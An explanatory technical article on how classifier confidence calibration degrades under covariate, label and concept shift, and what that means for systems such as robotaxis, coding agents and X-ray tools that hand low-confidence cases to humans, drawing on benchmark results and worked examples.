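# Model calibration under distribution shift and what its failure means for self-triggered escalation

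## What are calibration, distribution shift and self-triggered escalation?

In self-triggered escalation, a machine handles a case alone when its confidence is high and hands the case to a human when its confidence is low. Waymo's robotaxis work roughly like this. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) puts the number of remote agents on duty worldwide at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agents answer requests from the driving software rather than monitoring the cars continuously. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) gives the example of a construction site with unusually arranged cones. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close, an agent looks at the camera feeds and replies, and the software takes the reply into account while keeping control of the car.

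A driverless vehicle rarely needs human help on ordinary lanes and junctions, because developers have had millions of miles on which to train and test the software there. The request channel exists for situations that developers can't list in advance, such as odd arrangements of cones. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described its own remote assistance to a US senator in much the same way, with an unusual road closure as the example. The design therefore relies most on the confidence signal where developers had the least data to check it against.

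Waymo is only a partial example of self-triggered escalation. In a February 2026 letter to the same senator, the company said that its software also sends requests in ambiguous situations where it "can confidently proceed", and that the software resolves most requests before an agent answers.

AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks with tools, escalate too. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied 500,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that it stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic took this as a sign of some calibration, but warned that the agent might still be stopping at the wrong moments. Some operators also adjust the threshold for escalation as conditions change. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that can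 adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. In the simplest version of the design, the system escalates when its confidence is below a set threshold and otherwise acts alone.

### Calibration

A threshold at 90% makes sense only if "90%" means something. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated when

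$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of the cases that get 80% confidence, 80% are right. The probability in this definition runs over a particular population of cases, so calibration belongs to a model and a population together, never to the model alone.

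No finite test set can check the definition at every value of $p$. Researchers therefore sort the cases into $M$ bins by confidence (Guo and colleagues used 15) and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Suppose a classifier answers 100 cases, and its confidence takes only three values:

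| Confidence | Cases | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 6 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.06 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.07$, or 7%. The classifier is overconfident in the first two groups and slightly underconfident in the last. Its average confidence, 83%, exceeds its accuracy, 78%, by only five points, because the underconfidence in the last group offsets part of the overconfidence in the others. The ECE uses absolute values, which prevent this cancelling between bins but not within them. This is one reason the ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins.

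### Discrimination

If every confidence for the same 100 answers were replaced with 78%, the ECE would drop to zero, because 78 of the answers are right. But the confidences would be useless for deciding what to escalate, since a threshold below 78% would escalate nothing and a threshold above it would escalate everything. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) describes this as a known weakness of the ECE. A model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

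The constant lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the classifier in the table scores 0.69, which is better but not especially good.

Discrimination can also be perfect while calibration is poor. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to each of its 78 right answers and 85% to each of its 22 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is about 19%. Escalating answers below 80% confidence would catch none of the errors, while escalating those below 90% would catch them all. Someone with enough labelled cases could repair this model by adjusting its scores, but no adjustment can separate right answers from wrong ones if a model gives every answer the same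 score.

The Brier score penalizes both faults. In the simple case, where the only question is whether an answer is right, it is the average of $(\text{confidence} - \text{outcome})^2$, with the outcome equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a problem with many classes, Ovadia and colleagues average the squared differences over all the classes. Lower is better, and the score splits into three parts:

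$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

Uncertainty is how unpredictable the outcomes are before anyone looks at a case ($0.78 \times 0.22 = 0.172$ in the example). Resolution is how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy (0.016 for the classifier in the table), and reliability is the calibration penalty (0.005). The table's classifier therefore gets $0.172 - 0.016 + 0.005 = 0.161$, while the constant, with no penalty and no resolution, gets 0.172. The classifier has the better, lower score despite its miscalibration because it can tell some cases apart. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

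### Coverage and selective risk

Once there is a threshold $t$, two quantities describe what the system does with it. Writing $c(x)$ for the confidence on input $x$:

$$\text{coverage} = P\bigl(c(x) \ge t\bigr), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P\bigl(\text{wrong} \mid c(x) \ge t\bigr)$$

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts alone, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. With the table's classifier and a threshold of 90%, coverage is 50% and selective risk is 10%, compared with the 4% implied by the stated confidence. Lowering the threshold to 70% raises coverage to 80% and selective risk to 17.5% (14 errors in 80 cases), compared with an implied 10%. The right threshold for an operator depends on the harm from an error relative to the value of a human's time.

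Selective risk can differ widely from the accuracy figures that vendors and journals usually quote. ChestLink, a commercial tool for chest X-rays, labels each film "high-confidence normal" or "not high-confidence normal", and is designed to report on the first group without a radiologist. The radiology news site AuntMinnie described a Danish test of it on 1,529 patients' films. The tool cleared 120 of the 429 films that radiologists had judged normal, and it identified abnormal films with 99.1% sensitivity, so it must have missed about ten of the 1,100 abnormal films. It would therefore have acted alone on about 130 films, a coverage of 8.5%. Roughly 8% of those would have been abnormal, although 99.1% sensitivity could be mistaken for an error rate of about 1%. Louis Plesner, who led the study, said his group could not find a single major mistake, so the missed findings were presumably minor.

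*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses error-retention curves to compare systems without fixing a threshold. These curves rank a model's predictions by uncertainty, progressively replace the most uncertain ones with the true answers, and plot the error that remains. The area under the curve shrinks if the model becomes more accurate or if its uncertainty identifies errors better. The method assumes that human reviewers are always right, which real reviewers are not. It also uses only the order of the cases, so a model that reports 99% confidence on right answers and 85% on wrong ones would get a perfect score for uncertainty, even though an operator who took those percentages literally would set the wrong threshold.

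### Where the confidence comes from

A neural classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that $p_k$ is its confidence. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 87%.

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $T = 2$ the scores become 2, 1 and 0 and the confidence falls to 67%. The scores stay in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues popularized the procedure in 2017. They train the network, freeze it, run it on a held-out labelled tuning set, and choose the $T$ that minimizes the negative log-likelihood, a proper scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident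 errors. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, tuning and test data all come from the same distribution.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a calibration test that the statistician Cox devised in 1958. It proves that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that leaves every prediction unchanged. It also warns that if the model makes no errors on the tuning set, perhaps because the set is too small, the fit pushes confidence towards 100%.

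An ensemble gets its confidence by averaging the probabilities of several networks, which developers train separately on the same data from different random starting points. When the networks disagree, the averaged probabilities are spread more evenly across the possible answers, so confidence drops. Malinin and colleagues also use the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. An ensemble needs several times the computing and memory of a single network.

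Bayesian methods are meant to produce similar variety within one network by treating its weights as uncertain. Computing the exact distribution over the weights is infeasible for a large network, so practitioners approximate it. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units. Monte Carlo dropout also switches off random units at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times and averages the results. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the weights, often an independent bell curve for each, and averages predictions over weights drawn from it.

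A language model also gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one), because it applies the softmax to its whole vocabulary at each step. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers because the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris". Mattei and Loureiro therefore distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns whether answers to questions are right.

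Verbalized confidence is a number the model writes when the user asks how confident it is, so it doesn't require token probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts an agent to write, at every step, a confidence and a separate "request uncertainty" from 0.0 to 1.0. A request uncertainty of 0.0 means the goal specifies every detail, 0.5 means it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1.0 means critical details are missing. Separating the two is useful because an agent can be capable of doing a task and still not know which task the user wants.

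A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output) to predict whether the model's answer is right. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

### Three kinds of shift

All of these signals depend on data from before deployment, through the model's training and often a tuning step. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution $p$ of this source data and the distribution $q$ of the target data, which the system receives in use.

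In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for a given input does not. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, write this as $q(x) \neq p(x)$ with $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. For example, a new X-ray machine may change the contrast of a hospital's films without changing whether a given film shows a fracture.

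In label shift, the class frequencies change but the appearance of each class does not, so $q(y) \neq p(y)$ while $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. For example, pneumonia is more common in winter. This can greatly change how confident a model should be, even though no single film looks unusual. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia in summer, and films with a certain appearance come from healthy patients 95% of the time. If 30% of patients have pneumonia in winter, then by Bayes' rule only 83% of films with that appearance come from healthy patients. A model that is still 95% confident that these patients are healthy is now overconfident.

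In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$. For example, if a medical body lowers the size at which a lung nodule counts as suspicious, some X-rays that were previously considered normal will need follow-up. Hospitals can expect all three kinds of shift. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) lists imaging hardware, patient demographics and diagnostic criteria among the reasons such tools degrade over time.

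Real shifts usually combine more than one kind, and researchers use the names loosely. Malinin and colleagues use "concept drift" for weather data whose distribution changes over time. Their benchmark uses data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April for training, and data from snowy and polar climates between May and July for testing. This changes both the inputs and how often each kind of precipitation occurs.

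Ovadia and colleagues also distinguish near shifts from far ones. In a near shift, such as when a photograph of a cat is blurred, the right class is still one the model can choose. In a far shift, the input belongs to none of the model's classes, so every answer is wrong and any high confidence is misplaced.

Temperature scaling has no built-in protection against any of this because, as Salvador and colleagues note, it assumes that what was calibrated on $p$ will work on $q$. What the operator notices depends on whether confidence falls. If it does, requests for help pile up, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes happening when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic signals. If accuracy falls but confidence does not, coverage stays the same, selective risk rises, and no request goes out.

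## Why does confidence come apart from accuracy on unfamiliar inputs?

### Changed mixtures

Calibration can fail even when the new setting contains only familiar kinds of cases. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to each case in a group that is half easy and half hard. It gets all of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones right, so its accuracy is also 80%. It then moves to a setting where 90% of the group is hard. Accuracy falls to $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.64$, while confidence stays at 80%. The model and the right answer to each case are unchanged, so this is a pure covariate shift.

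The original 80% was an average of two numbers and was correct for neither kind of case. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this hidden error the grouping loss. Write $S$ for the confidence, $C$ for the accuracy among all cases with that confidence, $Q$ for the true probability that the answer to a particular input is right, and $Y$ for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The expected Brier score then splits into

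$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Before the shift, the calibration loss in the example is zero and the grouping loss is 0.04, because every case's true probability is 20 percentage points away from 80%. After the shift, the calibration loss is 0.0256 and the grouping loss is 0.0144, which still add up to 0.04. The confidence on each case is as wrong as before, but in the new mixture of cases the errors no longer average to zero.

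*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example of confidence that roughly matches accuracy on average but not within subgroups. The paper studies a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, had answered correctly, already adjusted to be calibrated within each topic. Among computer-security answers with a predicted 70–80% chance of being right, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest, while confidence was about 76% in both groups. These figures imply that the less accurate group made up about 39% of the answers. If trickier questions raised that share to 80%, accuracy would drop to about 58% and confidence would hardly change.

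A language model's mix of inputs can change simply because its users ask about different things. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) notes that a model that is perfectly calibrated overall could still be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that language models tend to be more overconfident about obscure entities than about popular ones. A move from general to specialist questions would therefore probably make them overconfident overall.

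A model that gave the correct probability for every input, which is a stronger property than calibration, would have stayed calibrated through the shift in the opening example. It would have given the easy cases 100% and the hard ones 60%, so its average confidence would have fallen to 64% along with its accuracy. The same holds for any covariate shift, which by definition leaves the probability of each answer given the input unchanged. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) makes the same point about models that predict quantities. Such a model would not stay calibrated under label shift, where the correct probability for the same input changes, as in the earlier pneumonia example.

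As Perez-Lebel and colleagues note, nobody can in general guarantee correct probabilities for every input. A detailed input such as an X-ray film occurs only once, and we can't tell from a single right answer whether the chance of success was 60% or 100%. Multicalibration is a compromise that requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap. According to *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024), a multicalibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift if the collection of groups is rich enough to describe the shift. In the opening example, two groups (easy and hard) would be enough. But somebody has to choose the right groups in advance, and in the computer-security case grouping by topic was not enough.

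I doubt that changed proportions explain most of the trouble on truly new inputs.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs and found substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and origami of the same objects, but little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A language model they tuned on five question topics also showed grouping loss on five new topics, but no sign of it on the original five. If the source data contain few hidden subgroups, changing their proportions can't do much harm. But the method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, so it may have missed some subgroups in the familiar data.

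### Extrapolation

On a new kind of input, a network's confidence depends on how its formula happens to continue beyond the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the data in almost every direction. Their proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero.

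One dimension is enough to see why. Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their scores is $2x$. The softmax then gives the leading class a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

for positive $x$. At $x = 1$ this is 0.88, and at $x = 5$ it is 0.99995. If all the training data lie between −1 and 1, the network is far more confident at 5, where it has no data, than anywhere in its training set.

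The general proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line that leaves a convex region can never re-enter it, so a line going outwards eventually reaches a region it never leaves. In that region, the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the softmax turns this growing gap into near-certainty. The only exceptions arise when two classes have exactly the same slope, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

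Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger inputs. With $T = 2$, the score difference becomes $x$, and the network reaches 0.99995 confidence at $x = 10$ instead of $x = 5$.

"Far away" here means numerically far, and pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't directly cover valid images. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they moved the results back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. The effect was milder on natural images. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, all of which it misclassified.

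The theorem applies more directly to measurements without a fixed range. A typical blood glucose reading is 5 in millimoles per litre and 90 in milligrams per decilitre. A network trained on readings in millimoles per litre could become extremely confident if a hospital's software sent it readings in milligrams per decilitre.

The growth in confidence comes from the architecture, not the softmax. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on closeness to stored training examples. Far from these examples, every score shrinks towards zero and the classes get nearly equal probability. For ordinary networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class whose probability dominates far from the data.

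Many newer networks include layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In their small experiments, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while networks with layer normalization levelled off. This removes the unlimited growth in Hein's theorem, but confidence can still be very high, since a score difference that levels off at 10 gives 99.995% confidence.

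### Bayesian approximations

The one-dimensional example treats the weight of 2 as exact. A Bayesian would say that the data leave some doubt about it, and that this doubt should matter more at $x = 5$ than at $x = 1$. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that this helps. Suppose the weight follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation $s$. Their approximation gives a confidence of

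$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{2x}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2x^2/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For large $x$, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to $x$, so confidence approaches a ceiling:

| $x$ | Weight exactly 2 | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 78% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 96% | 83% |

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence has a ceiling in two-class ReLU networks, even if only the last layer gets this treatment. The ceiling depends partly on the prior, the distribution the developer assumes for the weights before seeing any data. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but also near it, where the network may become underconfident. A ceiling of 96% is still far too high if the network is only guessing. The same three researchers acknowledge this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension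 for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), where they add a term that makes the network maximally uncertain far from the data.

A more faithful Bayesian calculation isn't necessarily safer. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. The posterior, the distribution over weights after training, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the data. A black pixel has the value zero, so a weight that multiplies a corner pixel has no effect on any training prediction. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of that weight, and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior.

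Now suppose noise gives a corner pixel a brightness $b$. The network multiplies $b$ by a weight $w$ drawn at random from the prior. Positive and negative draws don't cancel, because a ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative. If $w$ follows a standard bell curve and the unit receives nothing else, its average output is about $0.4b$ instead of zero, and this spurious signal goes on to the next layer. Ordinary training avoids the problem because it usually includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes any weight that doesn't help fit the data towards zero. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same problem arises not only for dead pixels but for any weighted sum of the inputs that is constant across the training data.

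On heavily pixelated photographs, a 20-layer Bayesian network was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for an ordinarily trained one, although the Bayesian network was more than 5 points better on clean photographs. These figures don't show how far confidence fell with accuracy. The Bayesian result also comes from a method that uses a great deal of computation to approximate the true posterior closely. Approximations that need less computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout, stay closer to ordinary training and lose less accuracy under distribution shift.

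Where there is no data, the prior determines how uncertain the network is. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which only two hypotheses are possible and they disagree about every input. A little data from one small region can rule out one of them, and the uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, even where there is no data. Real networks can represent far more than two functions, but the prior still favours some ways of extending a function beyond the data over others. The paper shows two priors for the same network that both fit the data well but give very different uncertainties elsewhere.

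They also argue that good generalization and caution can conflict. For data from a repeating pattern, they compared a prior that favours repeating functions with one that assumes only that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The repeating prior had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029, with wide error margins), but its uncertainty did not rise with distance from the data. This is badly wrong unless the pattern continues.

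### Ensembles

An ensemble lowers its confidence when its members disagree, so it gives no warning when they all make the same mistake. Suppose technicians at one hospital put a marker on X-ray films taken at the bedside, and most bedside patients have pneumonia. Every network trained on these films is likely to learn to treat the marker as a sign of pneumonia. A second hospital puts the marker on every film. If all ten members of an ensemble give a healthy patient there a 97% chance of pneumonia, the ensemble's average is also 97%.

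The size of the effect depends on how much the networks' errors overlap. If five networks are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, all five are wrong together on only 0.03% of cases. If the errors come entirely from a shared cue, all five are wrong together on 20% of cases, with no disagreement among them.

Ensemble members are likely to share some errors, partly because they all learn from the same data. Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit of an ensemble from five members, although going up to 50 still helped a little. Adding members averages out differences caused by random initialization, but it can't remove an error that every member learns from the training data.

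The dead-pixel argument provides another reason. Ordinary training pushes the weights on a constantly black pixel towards zero in every ensemble member, which protects the ensemble from noise there. But if that part of the image later showed something important, such as an implanted device in a region that was empty on every training film, no member's output would change. The device would therefore not cause the members to disagree.

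When ensemble members do disagree, their disagreement is a useful warning, but their averaged confidence may still be wrong. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that ensembles are less well calibrated on inputs where their members disagree more, even on familiar data. They were examining a proposal to estimate a network's error rate without labels, using the disagreement between two separately trained networks. The estimate works if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, but checking that requires labels. In the extreme case of the shared cue, the estimate would be 0% and the true error rate 20%.

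### Concept shift

In concept shift the right answers change while the inputs may look exactly the same, and then no method can detect the change from the inputs alone. Imagine two worlds, A and B, with the same distribution of inputs but different right answers. Let $D$ be any detector that looks at $n$ unlabelled inputs and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Since the inputs have the same distribution in both worlds,

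$$P_A\bigl(D(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \text{alarm}\bigr) = P_B\bigl(D(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \text{alarm}\bigr)$$

If A is the environment before the shift and B the one after it, the chance that $D$ detects the shift equals the chance that it raises a false alarm. This holds however sophisticated $D$ is. It applies to softmax confidence, ensemble disagreement and a probe on the network's activations, because all of them are computed from the input.

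In the earlier lung-nodule example, suppose the size limit drops from 8 to 6 millimetres, and 5% of a hospital's films show a nodule between those sizes. A model that was 98% confident that these films needed no follow-up is still 98% confident, so its coverage doesn't change, but it is now wrong about all of them.

New labels can reveal the error. If radiologists apply the new rule to 60 randomly chosen films, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them shows it. Other information, such as the announcement of the new guideline, can help. Label shift is also easier to notice, because a change in how common each class is usually changes the mix of inputs too.

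Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, list this kind of change in the relationship between inputs and answers among the ways that confidence-based escalation can fail. They studied cascades, in which a model that needs less compute passes cases to one that needs more when the first model's confidence is low. Even if the second model is an expert, the first may keep cases it should have passed on, because its probabilities still reflect the old relationship.

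Personal preferences can change in the same way. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that guarantees designed for covariate shift don't cover such changes. A traveller who used to prefer the cheapest flight may now prefer the shortest but still type the same request.

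## How far do classifiers' uncertainty estimates degrade under shift?

### The 2019 benchmark

Most later work on this question builds on Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 benchmark. They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on data altered by known amounts. For images, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. They compared up to seven methods of estimating confidence: the plain softmax, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, and versions of the last two that treat only the network's last layer as uncertain.

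The table gives the ECE on altered data. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and Criteo contains online advertisements that users did or didn't click. "Upper quartile" means that a quarter of the altered test sets gave a higher ECE.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, upper quartile |
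| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | not tested | 25.4% |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5% | 27.5% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% |

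Temperature scaling helped on corrupted photographs, but its advantage shrank as calibration got harder. On CIFAR-10, its lower-quartile expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.2%, slightly better than the ensemble's 3.1%, but its upper-quartile ECE was much worse. The ensemble's lead doesn't seem to come from size alone, since Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in single networks didn't improve calibration under medium or strong corruption.

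The methods ranked differently on the advertising data. The researchers replaced some of each advertisement's attributes with random values to imitate categories that come and go over time. Temperature scaling then did worse than the plain softmax, the ensemble had no advantage in ECE, and dropout did best. Variational inference was hard to train on these data and did badly throughout, although it had been the most robust method on rotated and shifted handwritten digits. So a method's success on one kind of data is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

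In the hardest test, the classifiers learned to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, with an accuracy of around 80%, and then received a mixture of sequences from those ten classes and 60 new ones. Even with the best method, an ensemble, less than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct. Every prediction for a sequence from a new class is wrong by definition, so this figure depends partly on how many of those sequences were in the mixture. But a useful confidence score would have been below 90% for most of them.

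*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with an 18-layer network, using only the strongest corruptions. A single network's accuracy fell from 94% to 56%, and its ECE rose from 3.4% to 32.3%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on the corrupted images was still about 88%. With dropout, ECE rose from 2.1% to 25.1%. The ensemble did best, but its ECE still rose from 0.7% to 20.6%, which is very poor.

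They also tested BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by sharing one set of weights among its members, with small adjustments for each. Its ECE under corruption was 30.8%, close to that of a single network. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, its members hardly ever disagreed.

### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and found more encouraging results than earlier work. The best calibrated models included vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the sliding filters (convolutions) of earlier networks. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as corruption increased, so gradually that Minderer and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy probably mattered more in practice. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary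 photographs, but better calibrated under strong corruption.

Some image models from the early 2020s are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, unlike the overconfident networks in the 2019 benchmark. These models, which include ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. As image corruption gets stronger, their accuracy falls, but so does their ECE. For older models, such as the convolutional network ResNet-50, the ECE rises.

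Underconfidence in these newer models is easy to correct on familiar data, where temperature scaling and more flexible adjustments work well, but the same corrections can worsen calibration on shifted data. ImageNet-V2 is a moderate shift because its 10,000 newer photographs were collected by closely following the original procedure. Even so, recalibration raises EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-A is a harsher test, with 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong. Some recalibration that helps on ImageNet-V2 raises the ECE on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 and an older vision transformer, however, benefit from recalibration on both sets.

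This doesn't make the older models preferable. Even under severe shift, the newer models have a lower ECE after recalibration than the older ones.

The newer models' unusual behaviour disappears on medical images. When developers adapt ConvNeXt and BEiT to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupt the photographs, calibration error rises with classification error, as it does for older networks. ConvNeXt still has a much lower ECE than ResNet under these corruptions. The falling ECE on ImageNet most likely comes from training on huge numbers of similar web photographs rather than from the architecture alone. Temperature scaling works about as well on uncorrupted skin images as on ordinary photographs, but less well on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans.

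Broad pretraining still appears to help outside web photographs. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on eight image tasks with real-world shifts, several of them medical. Those adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

### Satellite images under cloud

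Pretraining gave much less protection in a recent test on satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a small classifier, or head, on top of each, a common way to use such models. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

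| | Clean images | Cloud, level 3 | Cloud, level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, all 16 encoders | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| ECE, satellite and aerial encoders | 3.4% | 40% | 56% |
| ECE, photograph encoders | 3.8% | 24% | 39% |

Level 5 covers the whole image in cloud, so low accuracy is expected, but a calibrated model would have reported a confidence of about 15%. Sensor noise did even more damage than cloud, and motion blur did much less. At level 3 of motion blur, 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 20%.

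Pretraining on satellite images made no meaningful difference on clean data but was associated with worse overconfidence under shift. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this is because satellite encoders' outputs change less when an image degrades, which gives the classification head a weaker signal to lower its confidence. Their evidence is correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, does not fit the pattern. Its outputs change little, but it is among the better calibrated under cloud.

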